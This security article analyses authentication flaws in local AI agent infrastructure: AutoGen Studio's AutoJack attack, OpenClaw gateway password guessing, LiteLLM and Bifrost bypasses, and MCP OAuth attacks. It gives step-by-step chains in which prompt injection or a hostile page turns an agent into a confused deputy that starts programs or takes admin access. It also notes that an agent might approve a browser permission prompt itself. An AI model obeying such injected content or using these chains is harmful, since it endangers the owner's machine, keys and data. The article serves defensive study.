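AutoGen is Microsoft Research's framework for systems of several agents, and AutoGen Studio is a web interface for building prototypes with it. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on AutoGen Studio that it named AutoJack. The demonstration used an agent that summarised web pages and ran on the same machine as AutoGen Studio:

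1. A user gave the agent the address of a hostile page. Microsoft notes that an attacker could also steer an agent there through prompt injection, for instance in a comment on a news site.
2. The agent opened the page in a headless browser, which is a browser without a visible window. The page's script opened a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio's MCP route on localhost.
3. AutoGen Studio's list of permitted origins contained only `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`. According to Microsoft, the connection satisfied it because the agent's browser was local.
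4. AutoGen Studio did not ask for a login. Its authentication code skipped the MCP routes, since the designers expected the code behind those routes to do its own check, and that code had none. Turning on a GitHub or Microsoft login protected the rest of the application but not these routes.
5. The MCP route took the name of a program from the request's address and started it with the developer's rights. Its purpose was to launch MCP servers over stdio, but it accepted any program. In the demonstration, the Windows calculator opened on the developer's desktop.

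Microsoft calls the agent a confused deputy, because the attacker used its position on the machine to reach AutoGen Studio.

Microsoft's explanation of step 3 is incomplete. A headless browser, like an ordinary one, takes the Origin header from the page's address, so a page from `attacker.example` should send `http://attacker.example` and fail the check. Microsoft writes that the script's origin is whatever site the agent visited, yet concludes that the header passes. The demonstration ran on a single workstation, so the hostile page may have come from a localhost address. AutoGen Studio may also have failed to enforce its list of allowed origins, which would fit Microsoft's classification of the flaw as missing origin validation.

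The bypass is much clearer with tools that let an agent run code, which Microsoft also mentions. A Python program can open the WebSocket itself and send any Origin header or none. An agent with such a tool is in the same position as the housemate's program in the table, and only a login would have stopped it.

The fix changed steps 4 and 5. The MCP routes now go through the normal login. Before connecting to the WebSocket, a client must submit the program's details, and AutoGen Studio stores them under a random identifier. The WebSocket accepts only a stored identifier that hasn't been used yet, so a hostile page can no longer put a command in the address. Microsoft advises developers to list the programs that a service may start, but doesn't include such a list among the changes to AutoGen Studio. If the owner runs AutoGen Studio with logins turned off, another local program could probably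 still submit a program's details and then connect with the identifier.

### Which AutoGen Studio builds were affected

Microsoft states that the vulnerable route was never in a release on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads* reports that it existed only in early builds on GitHub. But The Hacker News (2026) downloaded the packages and found the route in two pre-releases on PyPI.

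These accounts differ because Microsoft inspected only the current stable version, 0.4.2.2. The standard installation command skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so most users never received the vulnerable code. But the pre-releases were public, and pepy.tech's download statistics page, *autogenstudio*, dates the second to 23 July 2025. Morph's copy of the project's history dates the fix to 11 March 2026.

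| Build of AutoGen Studio | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|
| 0.4.2.2, the stable version on PyPI | No, it has no MCP route |
| 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, pre-releases on PyPI | Yes |
| GitHub main branch, from the arrival of the MCP route until commit b047730 | Yes |
| GitHub main branch from commit b047730 onwards | No |

In June 2026, users of the pre-releases had no corrected version on PyPI and had to install from GitHub. The Hacker News reported no attacks outside Microsoft's research.

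Microsoft also recommends separating a browsing agent from privileged local services by running it under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. An agent under another account can still connect to AutoGen Studio's port, but a container or virtual machine normally has its own loopback interface, so `localhost` inside it does not reach the developer's services. Running AutoGen Studio itself under a restricted account is still worthwhile, because any program an attacker starts through it would have only that account's rights.

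### Browser permission prompts

Browser makers have begun to restrict websites' access to local services in the browser itself. Chrome's Local Network Access feature asks the user for permission before a page from a public website can send a request to the user's own machine or local network. QZ, which makes software that websites contact on the user's computer, reports that the prompt for loopback requests describes the permission as "Access other apps and services on this device".

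Chrome introduced the feature in stages. Google (2025) announced it in June 2025 as an option for testing in Chrome 138, and listed WebSockets among the connections it did not yet cover. Chrome 142 turned on the prompts for ordinary requests in October. According to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026), Chrome extended the restrictions on 7 April 2026 to WebSockets and to WebTransport, a newer kind of two-way connection. Until then, a page could still open a WebSocket to a local service without a prompt.

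In current Chrome, a page attacking the old Claude Code extension would therefore trigger a prompt. DNS rebinding should also fail, because Chrome checks the address a name resolves to. The page in the example could not ask for permission, because Chrome shows the prompt only for secure pages and `http://rebind.example` is unencrypted. If the attacker served the page over HTTPS, the browser would require a valid certificate from the mail service.

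Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, proposed the WebSocket restrictions in an *Intent to Ship* (2026), which reports that about 0.1% of page loads opened a WebSocket to a local address. Some of those pages were probably checking visitors for fraud, which suggests that people will see prompts from sites with no obvious need for local access. The proposal excludes Android's WebView, the component that displays web pages inside other apps, and records no position from the makers of Firefox or Safari. In spring 2026, Visualware, a maker of network-testing software, reported that Edge, Brave and Opera had the same restrictions as Chrome, while Firefox and Safari did not enforce them.

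Even in Chrome, some requests reach loopback without a prompt. Chrome exempts navigations of the whole tab, so a page can still send the tab to a local address or submit a form there, though its script can't read the reply. A page served from loopback can also contact other loopback ports without a prompt, because the restrictions apply only to pages from outside the machine. Developers often preview unfinished websites on a local port, so the restrictions don't cover those pages.

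An agent's browser is harder to protect this way because the prompt relies on a person to judge the request. In a headless browser, nobody is there to answer the prompt, so the outcome depends on how the developer configured the browser. An agent that operates a visible browser might accept the prompt itself, especially if it reads on the page that the task requires access.

The permission is also broad. Chrome has had separate permissions for the local network and loopback since version 145, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* for that change, but the loopback permission covers all loopback addresses. If the owner lets a website use a label printer through a local helper program, that permission also lets the website try the mail service's port.

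## Passwords, tokens and device pairing in local gateways

A loopback connection doesn't identify the program behind it, so most gateways require a secret from their clients. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, whose login is well documented and once failed badly. Its gateway listens on port 18789 of the loopback interface by default and serves two kinds of clients. Operators, such as the web dashboard and the command-line program, instruct the agent and change its settings. Nodes are devices, such as a phone or a second computer, that let the agent use their cameras, contacts or command lines. Anyone who logs in as an operator with full permissions can therefore reach every connected device.

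### How a client logs in

OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes a login that combines a shared secret with a key belonging to the device:

1. The client generates a key pair: a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it can show to anyone. Its device ID is a fingerprint of the public key, meaning a short value computed from it.
2. The client opens a WebSocket to the gateway. The gateway sends a challenge that contains the time and a nonce, a value it uses only once.
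3. The client sends a `connect` request with the gateway's token or password, the role and permissions it wants, its device ID, its public key and a signature. The signature covers the nonce, the token, the role and the permissions.
4. The gateway compares the token or password with the one in its configuration. It also checks that the device ID matches the public key, that the nonce is the one it just sent, that the signed time is recent and that the signature is valid.
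5. If the device is new, the gateway creates a pairing request for the owner to approve or reject. The request expires after five minutes.
6. After approval, the gateway records the device in its database and issues a device token, which is valid for that device and role. The client stores the token.
7. On later connections, the client can present the device token instead of the shared secret. It still has to sign a new nonce each time.

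### What the device key adds

The gateway sends a different nonce at each login, so someone who captures a signature can't reuse it as they could a password. A stolen device token is normally useless by itself, because the thief can't produce a new signature without the private key. The signature also covers the permissions, so an attacker can't change a signed request for read access into one for administrator access.

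The key is weak evidence of which program is using it. The client keeps it in its own folder, where a malicious package running under the owner's account can probably copy it along with the token. If the package has the shared secret, it can also generate its own key and register as a new device.

The signature also applies only to WebSocket logins. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that the shared secret gives full operator access through the gateway's HTTP interface, even if the caller requests less. If the laptop's owner gave the browsing agent the secret to read one conversation, the agent could also approve new devices. OpenClaw recommends a separate gateway for each group of callers that should not trust one another.

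The challenge does not prove to the client that it has reached the real gateway. For a remote gateway, the client can store the fingerprint of the expected TLS certificate and refuse any other. Loopback connections usually have no TLS, so an impostor on port 18789 could collect the shared secret.

### Who approves a new device

To connect a second computer, the owner can copy a setup link from the dashboard. According to OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, the link contains the gateway's address, a token that works once and expires after ten minutes, and, where possible, the fingerprint of the gateway's certificate. The new computer exchanges this token for its own lasting credential, so someone who finds the link later cannot use it.

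The gateway can also automatically approve a computer on a private network. It logs in to that computer over SSH, a protocol for remote command-line access, asks for its device ID and public key, and approves the request only if both match those in the request. This is much better evidence than a network address, because another machine on the same network can't supply the key from the owner's account.

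The owner approves a node in two steps, first admitting the device and then approving the commands it offers, such as taking a picture. If the device later offers more commands, they stay blocked until the owner approves them. The setup link and the SSH check grant both approvals at once for the device's first set of commands.

By default, OpenClaw skips the prompt for programs on the gateway's own machine. The rationale is that someone who can run programs there can usually read the gateway's token anyway. An attack in February 2026 used this exception.

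### The OpenClaw password flaw

On 26 February 2026, the security company Oasis published Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), which shows how a web page could take over the agent:

1. The victim opened a malicious page in an ordinary browser, and its script opened a WebSocket to the gateway, which browsers then allowed.
2. The gateway enforced its Origin check for the dashboard but not for some other types of client. A client states its own type, so the script could choose one that avoided the check.
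3. The script tried one password after another. The gateway limited failed logins from elsewhere, but it didn't count, slow or log failures from loopback. The researchers managed hundreds of guesses per second from a browser.
4. Once the script had the password, it registered as a new device. The gateway approved it without a prompt because the connection came from loopback.
5. The script now had administrator permissions. It could send messages to the agent, read the configuration and logs, and list the connected devices.

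The researchers carried out the whole attack from an unrelated website, and the user saw no sign of it. An attacker could have told the agent to search the victim's Slack messages for API keys or to run commands on a paired computer. The device key did not prevent the attack, because a script can generate a key and sign a challenge like any other client.

The project's own advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". It affected only gateways that used a password, and the attacker had to guess that password in a feasible time. These conditions matter because Oasis Security described a takeover from "any website", and OpenClaw's setup now generates a random token by default. People who had chosen a memorable password were in real danger. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 5.7 under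 version 4.

The flaw's official number is CVE-2026-32025, and OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) links it to the same advisory. Some web pages call it CVE-2026-25253, but that number belongs to a different OpenClaw flaw.

### How long guessing takes

The time needed to guess a secret depends on the number of possible secrets and the rate of guessing. At 300 guesses per second, a script gets through a list of 10,000 common passwords in about 33 seconds. A random 128-bit token has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. On average, an attacker has to try half of them, which takes about 1.8 × 10^28 years at the same rate.

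| Secret | Possible values | Average time at 300 guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| Password from a list of 10,000 | 10^4 | 17 seconds |
| Password from a list of one million | 10^6 | 28 minutes |
| Eight random lowercase letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | 11 years |
| Random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.8 × 10^28 years |

Even eight letters would have been hard to guess at this speed if a computer had picked them at random. But people tend to choose words and patterns that appear on attackers' lists, so a limit on guesses is very important for passwords, while it makes almost no difference for a long random token.

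### What the fix changed and what it left

The OpenClaw team released version 2026.2.25 within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the Origin header of other browser clients as well as the dashboard's. It also limits failed logins from those clients, even on loopback, and no longer pairs them without a prompt.

These changes concern browsers. OpenClaw still avoids locking out other local programs, because a malicious program could then enter wrong passwords on purpose until the owner's own command-line program lost access. Instead, the gateway waits longer and longer before replying to wrong passwords. But it compares the password before the delay starts, so a program that opens many connections at once can still guess quickly. The housemate's program could do this and would soon guess a password taken from a short list.

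The gateway still pairs non-browser programs on loopback without asking the owner. The reason for doing so is weak on this laptop, because the housemate can reach the port but can't read the owner's files. A device key then adds very little protection, since any program with the right password can register one. For Macs with several users, OpenClaw suggests the setting `autoApproveLocal: false`, which makes the owner approve every new device.

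A strong secret matters more than any other setting. The gateway refuses to start if the secret is blank, is the word `undefined` or `null`, or is an example copied from published instructions. Its security audit also warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters, but length is only a rough guide to strength. A line from a well-known song is long enough to pass and may still be on a list of passwords that attackers try.

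The February fix also did not cover browser connections that arrive through a trusted proxy, a separate program that logs users in and forwards their requests to the gateway. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), published two weeks after the Oasis report, describes how these connections could bypass the Origin check, which let untrusted websites obtain administrator access. OpenClaw can also accept users without a token if the private-network service Tailscale has already identified them. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026), the developers intended this exception only for the dashboard's WebSocket, but the gateway applied it to HTTP requests too.

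### Where secrets leak

An attacker who can read the file where a token is stored doesn't need to guess the token. In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that many MCP tools, including the official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, store long-lived keys for other services in plain text.

The keys were usually first stored in the host application's configuration file. On macOS, the permissions on Claude Desktop's file let every account read it. Another user of the computer might still have been unable to open it, because macOS normally blocks other accounts from the surrounding Library folder. A malicious program running as the owner could have read the file, and a backup service might have copied it to the cloud.

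The host then passed the keys to each server as environment variables or command-line arguments. Environment variables keep a key out of the program's code, but they don't hide it from the owner's other programs. On Linux, a process can normally read the environment of another process under the same account. A child process also inherits its parent's variables unless the parent removes them, so a package that the coding agent installs may receive the agent's keys. Command-line arguments are more exposed because any account can list them on most Linux systems.

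Some users type a key into the conversation and rely on the model to pass it to the right server. The application may then save the key with the chat. Trail of Bits found that the code editors Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs that every account could read. A malicious MCP server might also get the key from the conversation.

A token file that others can change creates a different risk. A community-made server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token with file permissions that, on some systems, let other accounts replace it. An attacker could swap in a token for their own Figma account, and the victim would then unknowingly save confidential designs to the attacker's account.

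Tokens can also leak from a web page that is part of the client. Some local clients consist of a browser page and a proxy that starts tools on the same machine. The page holds a token that the proxy requires, so other websites can't use the proxy. If a malicious MCP server supplies a link that contains a script, and the client displays the link without checking it, the script runs in the client's page when the user clicks. It can then read the token and make the proxy start a program. An Origin check doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the client's page.

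OpenClaw faces a similar risk because its agent can write small web pages, called widgets, that the gateway serves, and prompt injection could influence what the agent writes. OpenClaw therefore advises treating widgets as untrusted and keeping them on a different origin from any page with special privileges.

Trail of Bits recommends using short-lived tokens where the other service supports them, and otherwise storing keys in the operating system's credential store, such as the macOS keychain. The store encrypts the keys, which protects them in backups and from other accounts. It protects them less well from programs run by the same user. On Windows, for instance, these programs can generally read one another's stored credentials.

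### LiteLLM and the token that failed its check

A gateway can have a strong, well-protected secret and still let in callers who don't know it. Callers to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which organisations send requests to many AI models and MCP servers, authenticate with a LiteLLM key. But some MCP servers behind LiteLLM use OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens, and need the caller's OAuth token. LiteLLM accepted the key and the token in the same header.

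According to the security firm Corgea, versions before 1.84.0 handled an invented token like this:

1. An attacker sent a request to LiteLLM's MCP address with a made-up bearer token.
2. LiteLLM checked the token as one of its own keys, and the check failed.
3. The code treated the failure as a sign that the token might be an OAuth token for the server behind the gateway. It replaced the failed result with an empty authentication record and carried on.
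4. The request reached the MCP tools.

It is reasonable for LiteLLM to pass on a token it can't check if the MCP server behind it will check the token. The vulnerable code didn't establish whether the server would do so. Version 1.84.0 first identifies every server the request targets and continues only if all of them use OAuth. If it can't identify a server, it rejects the request.

The flaw is CVE-2026-59822. CISA noted no exploitation when the official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), appeared in July. On 2 September, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The alert, which the Czech site viry.cz reproduces, lists it as "BerriAI LiteLLM Improper Authentication Vulnerability" (BerriAI develops LiteLLM). Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in CISA's KEV Catalog* (2026) gives a repair deadline of 16 September and describes the entry as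 the first MCP authentication failure in the catalog.

An attacker could list and call the MCP tools that LiteLLM offered. Digital Matters points out that the advisory doesn't include theft of the keys for AI models. A different LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, put those keys at risk by letting attackers read the gateway's database. CISA had added that flaw to the catalog in May.

Red Hat, which includes LiteLLM in some of its products, describes what looks like an earlier form of the same mistake in *CVE-2026-12773*. LiteLLM mishandled the same failed key checks, so an attacker could reach any MCP server that the administrator had opened to all keys. Version 1.81.16 fixed that problem, but the broader fallback remained until 1.84.0.

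*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), research for the security firm Wiz, examined about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Corgea gives the exact figures as 294 of 3,074 and the key as `sk-1234`. Before version 1.82.0, an administrator could submit Python code that LiteLLM ran inside its own process. On those older versions, anyone who logged in with the default key might therefore have been able to run code on the server.

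In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported more flaws in LiteLLM that could give an attacker control of the whole gateway. In December, OffSeq's Threat Radar (2026), a vulnerability database, listed a critical LiteLLM flaw that let callers read files without logging in.

### Bifrost and a login that was off by default

Bifrost, another open-source gateway for AI models, shipped with a working login for its management interface, but the login was turned off. Through that interface, a caller can register a stdio MCP server by giving Bifrost a command to run.

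The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker needed only one request to run a command on the gateway. Bifrost started the command before exchanging any MCP messages with the new server, so the command didn't have to start a real MCP server. It ran with the gateway's rights, which gave it access to the stored keys for every connected AI provider. Yuval Moravchick of the software company JFrog discovered the flaw, CVE-2026-90898, which is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An earlier flaw in AutoGen Studio's MCP route was much the same.

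Whether an attacker could send the request from another computer depended on the installation. The ordinary program listened only on localhost, where the housemate's program could still reach it. The official Docker image listened on every interface, so other computers could also send the request if the administrator published the port.

Bifrost 2.1.0 rejects unauthenticated attempts to register a stdio server. Version 2.0.0 had fixed only a related flaw that let unauthenticated callers make Bifrost download and load a plugin. JFrog's *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) traces the plugin flaw to the same default. The fixes block these two dangerous operations but don't require a login for the whole interface, so administrators should still turn the login on. JFrog also advises anyone who exposed the interface without a login to assume that an attacker got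 in and to replace all the keys.

### Checks that fail open

A check fails open if the service lets a request through when the check fails, can't run or has no settings. A check that fails closed rejects the request in those cases. Failing open is easy to overlook because legitimate callers' requests succeed whether or not the check works.

Gateways often accept unauthenticated callers because no one has configured a token. MCP-Bridge, which connects web requests to MCP servers, skipped its token check if the administrator hadn't set one. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28779*, it logged a warning and otherwise ran normally, even though callers could make it start programs. The mcp-router command-line tool required a token only if the user asked for one, and it listened on all interfaces. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-81094*, version 0.6.3 listens on loopback by default and refuses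 to start on any other address without a token. This is better than logging a warning, which may go unread for months, because users are likely to notice when the tool doesn't start.

In other cases, the check runs but lets the wrong requests through. The MCP server of Telnyx, a communications company, read callers' credentials in a mode that raised no error if they were missing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81098* (2026) adds that the server then called Telnyx with its own stored keys, making it a confused deputy for anyone who could reach the port. Kestra, a workflow automation tool, meant to let users open one public settings page without a login. Digital Matters explains that Kestra checked only the end of the address, so any address ending in `/configs` skipped the login. Attackers could use this to create a workflow and run code as the most powerful user in its container. CISA added that flaw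 to its catalog on the same day as LiteLLM's.

Developers can catch most of these mistakes by testing requests that should fail: one with no token, one with an invented token, and one to a server that doesn't exist. LiteLLM's developers added such tests along with their fix. The tests check that the gateway rejects a bad key when the server behind it doesn't use OAuth, when the gateway can't identify the server, and when a request names several servers and only some use OAuth.

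## OAuth for agent tools and what a client on a laptop can prove

The owner of a local gateway can copy the gateway's secret into each program that needs it. This doesn't work when a coding agent connects to another company's service, because the two developers may never have heard of each other. For these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth, which lets a user give a program a limited token instead of a password. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), revision 2026-07-28, makes authorization optional. HTTP servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules, and stdio servers should not.

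Suppose the laptop's owner wants the coding agent to update tickets in a project tracker. The tracker's MCP server is at `https://mcp.tracker.example`. A separate authorization server, at `https://login.tracker.example`, logs users in and issues tokens.

### From the first request to the token

1. The agent sends the tracker a request without a token. The tracker refuses it with the error 401 and points to a metadata document, which names the authorization server.
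2. The agent downloads the authorization server's own metadata. This includes its issuer, the web address that identifies it.
3. The agent obtains a client ID, which tells the authorization server which program is asking.
4. The agent generates a random value called a verifier and computes a hash of it, called the challenge. It opens the owner's browser at the authorization server with the client ID, the challenge, the permissions it wants, the tracker's address and a return address such as `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`, where the agent is listening.
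5. The owner logs in and approves the request.
6. The authorization server redirects the browser to the return address with a one-time code and, ideally, its issuer.
7. The agent checks the issuer and sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server. If the verifier's hash matches the challenge from step 4, the agent receives an access token.
8. The agent includes the token in every request. The tracker checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the tracker.

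The verifier and challenge are part of an OAuth extension called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The challenge is the SHA-256 hash of the verifier, and nobody can feasibly recover the verifier from it. A program that intercepts the code in step 6 therefore can't redeem it. An older variant, "plain", uses the verifier itself as the challenge, so a program that also sees the request in step 4 can redeem the code. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), in the same revision, tells clients to use the hash whenever they can and to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support.

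PKCE shows that the program redeeming the authorization code is the one that started the login. It doesn't identify that program, because anyone who starts a login, including an attacker, has a valid verifier.

The token may cover only some of the tracker's tools. If the agent has permission only to read tickets and tries to close one, the tracker should return a 403 error that includes the name of the missing permission. The agent can then send the owner back to the browser to approve that permission.

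| Who or what | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Login at the authorization server | How strong the login is, which MCP doesn't regulate |
| The coding agent | Client ID and PKCE | Whether the program using the ID is really the coding agent |
| The authorization server | TLS certificate and matching issuer | Whether its domain deserves trust |
| The tracker | TLS certificate | Whether its domain deserves trust |
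| The token | The tracker's check in step 8 | Whether the program presenting it is the one that received it |

The last row would change if the token worked only with a particular private key. MCP's basic flow uses bearer tokens, so a copy works as well as the original. To limit the damage from a copied token, the specification recommends short-lived access tokens. A client gets new access tokens with a refresh token, and the specification requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens for clients that can't keep a secret.

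### Why the coding agent cannot keep a secret

A web application can prove its identity to an authorization server with a secret that stays on its developer's machines. The coding agent runs on the user's laptop, so its developer would have to include the secret in every download, and anyone could extract it from their copy. Presenting the secret would prove only that the caller had once obtained the program. OAuth calls programs that can't keep a secret public clients. The *Checklist for Server Support for Native Apps* on oauth.com advises authorization servers not to assume that an installed program can keep a secret, and to require PKCE from public clients.

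Each installation could instead register and receive its own secret. But an unknown program can also register under the coding agent's name, and a malicious package could steal the secret like any other stored token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), revision 2026-07-28, gives clients three ways to obtain an ID, in order of preference:

- With pre-registration, the developer or the user arranges an ID with the authorization server beforehand.
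- With a client ID metadata document, the client's ID is a web address, such as `https://codingagent.example/client.json`. The document there lists the client's name and its permitted return addresses.
- With dynamic client registration, the client sends its name and return addresses to the authorization server and gets an ID at once.

Pre-registration is impractical for a client that may connect to thousands of servers, some of which don't exist yet when the client ships. Dynamic registration solves this, but Carleton and Parecki (2025) point out in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* that it makes authorization servers store an unlimited number of registrations and trust whatever clients claim about themselves.

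A metadata document is better evidence because only someone who controls `codingagent.example` can publish it there. The authorization server downloads the document, checks that the client ID in it matches the URL it came from, and rejects any return address the document doesn't list. An attacker therefore can't use the coding agent's name and have the authorization code sent to `attacker.example`.

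A client's metadata document can't contain a shared secret, since anyone can read it. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the current draft of the standard, allows public keys instead. This works well for a web application, which keeps the matching private key on its server. A desktop program would have to ship the private key in every download, where anyone could read it.

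### Who is listening on localhost

A metadata document proves that whoever controls the domain published that name and those return addresses. It doesn't prove that the program citing the document came from the same publisher. For a program on a laptop, the return address is usually on localhost, which means whatever program is listening on the computer where the browser runs. A malicious package could exploit this as follows:

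1. The package starts listening on a loopback port and generates a PKCE verifier.
2. It opens the owner's browser at the authorization server, with the coding agent's client ID and its own port in the return address.
3. The authorization server downloads the genuine metadata document, finds a localhost address in it, and shows the owner the coding agent's real name.
4. The owner approves, and the browser delivers the code to the package, which redeems it with its own verifier.

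Carleton and Parecki assumed that the attacker would take the real client's port, but *Authorization Security Considerations*, in the Model Context Protocol's draft revision, states that the attacker can use any port. Parecki and Smith explain that return addresses normally have to match exactly, but loopback addresses may use any port because desktop programs often pick one at random.

The housemate could try the same attack over loopback, but the housemate's program can't open the owner's browser, so the owner would have to click a link. If the owner is already logged in to the tracker, one more click might be enough.

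Revision 2026-07-28 requires the authorization server to show the host name of the return address, and recommends an extra warning when a client has only localhost addresses. These measures are weak against this attack because the real agent's return address also has the host name `localhost`. A careful owner might become suspicious if the page appeared unexpectedly, but not if the package waited until the owner was connecting the agent anyway.

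Stronger evidence has to come from outside the program. *Client ID Metadata Document*, a presentation to the IETF, the internet standards body, suggests published keys for web servers and attestation for phone apps, where the phone's operating system confirms the app's identity. Carleton and Parecki describe how the developer's server could check such an attestation and sign a short-lived statement for the client. They note that attestation services aren't available on every platform, and that an attacker could still relay requests to the signing server. Their proposal doesn't include a full solution, and in this respect it is no safer than dynamic registration.

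### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

An agent that connects to many services also deals with many authorization servers, and one of them may be malicious. Lauber, in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, a presentation by a product manager at Microsoft, describes how such a server can obtain a code that an honest one issued:

1. The agent starts a login at a malicious authorization server, perhaps because its name looks almost the same as the honest one's.
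2. The malicious server redirects the browser to the honest server, using the agent's client ID and return address.
3. The owner sees the genuine login page and approves. The honest server sends its code to the agent.
4. The agent still has the malicious server on record for this login, so it sends the code and the verifier there.
5. The attacker redeems the code at the honest server and keeps a copy of the token. If the attacker also passes the token to the agent, everything works and nobody notices.

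PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the agent hands over the verifier itself.

Revision 2026-07-28 added a check between steps 3 and 4. The client records the issuer before it opens the browser and compares it with the issuer in the response. In this attack, the response contains the honest server's issuer but the client recorded the malicious server's, so the client must stop before sending the code anywhere. It must make the comparison even if the server's metadata doesn't indicate that responses will include an issuer, because the attacker writes the malicious server's metadata.

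The client must also reject a response with no issuer if the metadata indicated that it would include one. Without that indication, the login continues even if the issuer is missing. The defence therefore fails when the honest server doesn't send its issuer. The revision recommends that servers send it but doesn't yet require it. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make it mandatory.

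The comparison is useful only if the recorded issuer is genuine. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (revision 2026-07-28) therefore requires the issuer in the metadata to be identical to the issuer the client used to find the metadata. If a metadata document at `attacker.example` names `honest.example` as its issuer, the client must reject it.

During discovery, the client fetches some URLs that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server chooses. A malicious server could supply `http://localhost:6379/` and make the client send a request to a database on the laptop. MCP's draft security guidance recommends that clients require HTTPS and block private and loopback addresses, with exceptions for development.

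The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the list of what revision 2026-07-28 altered, includes three more rules about registration:

- Dynamic registration is now deprecated in favour of metadata documents. It remains available for older authorization servers, and the project's policy gives deprecated features at least twelve months before removal.
- A client that still registers dynamically must state what type of application it is. Some authorization servers otherwise assume a web application and may reject localhost return addresses.
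- A client must store its registered credentials under the issuer that gave them out and never use them with another. If the tracker switches to a new authorization server, the agent has to register again. A metadata document's address works everywhere, so a client that uses one can skip this.

### A token for one server

Suppose the owner also connects the agent to a recipe service that uses the same authorization server as the tracker. A malicious recipe service could present the token it receives to the tracker. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, so the tracker can detect the misuse only by checking the token's audience, which is the service the authorization server issued it for.

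MCP clients must name the intended server in the `resource` parameter of both the authorization request and the token request. MCP servers must reject tokens meant for any other server. Some authorization servers ignore the parameter, but the client must still send it, and the MCP server must still find some way to verify that the token is meant for it.

Some MCP servers accept a token that belongs to another service and simply forward it. For example, a small company might offer MCP tools for the tracker, take the user's token for the tracker's own API and pass it along. This is called token passthrough, and it causes several problems:

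- The MCP server may be unable to read the token, so it can't distinguish between its clients.
- The tracker's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- Limits and checks that depend on the token's audience stop working.
- A thief with a stolen tracker token can use the MCP server to extract data.

MCP forbids token passthrough. The server must accept only tokens issued for itself and act as an OAuth client to obtain a separate token for the tracker's API. It then stores its own authorization for that API, and some servers use that authorization for any caller.

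### The consent-cookie attack on MCP proxies

An MCP server that connects clients to another company's API in this way is called an MCP proxy. Suppose a proxy gives agents access to a calendar service. The calendar's authorization server knows the proxy under a single client ID, no matter how many agents use the proxy. The Model Context Protocol's draft guidance describes an attack on this arrangement:

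1. The owner connects the coding agent through the proxy. The calendar's authorization server asks whether the proxy may use the calendar, the owner agrees, and the server stores a cookie in the browser to remember the answer.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address at `attacker.example`.
3. The owner clicks a link from the attacker that starts a login for the new client.
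4. The browser reaches the calendar's authorization server with the proxy's usual client ID and the cookie. The server skips its consent page.
5. The proxy receives the calendar's code and exchanges it for a token. It then issues a code of its own and sends it to `attacker.example`.
6. The attacker redeems that code and uses the owner's calendar through the proxy.

The proxy is a confused deputy. The owner agreed to let the proxy use the calendar, and the calendar's authorization server cannot detect that a different client is now using the proxy. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login.

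To fix this, the proxy must show its own consent page for each new client before it forwards the browser to the calendar's login. The page must name the client, the permissions and the return address, and the proxy must prevent other websites from embedding the page to trick the owner into clicking. The proxy must set the cookie that links the browser to the login only after the owner approves, because otherwise an attacker can bypass the page with a specially written request.

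The guidance lists dynamic registration as one of the conditions for the attack. Replacing it with metadata documents probably wouldn't prevent the attack, since an attacker can publish a document on their own domain. A proxy that accepts clients from any domain still needs the consent page.

### What two surveys of public servers measured

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each an MCP `initialize` request and confirmed 7,973 live servers. In a random sample of 100 of these, only one was not an MCP server.

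Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,312 used fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records.

The researchers then tested OAuth logins in detail on only 119 servers, and found at least one flaw in each. To choose them, they kept the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 that required no authentication, 573 that they couldn't test and 7 that behaved abnormally.

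| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Login works without PKCE or with the "plain" variant | 81 |
| Consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
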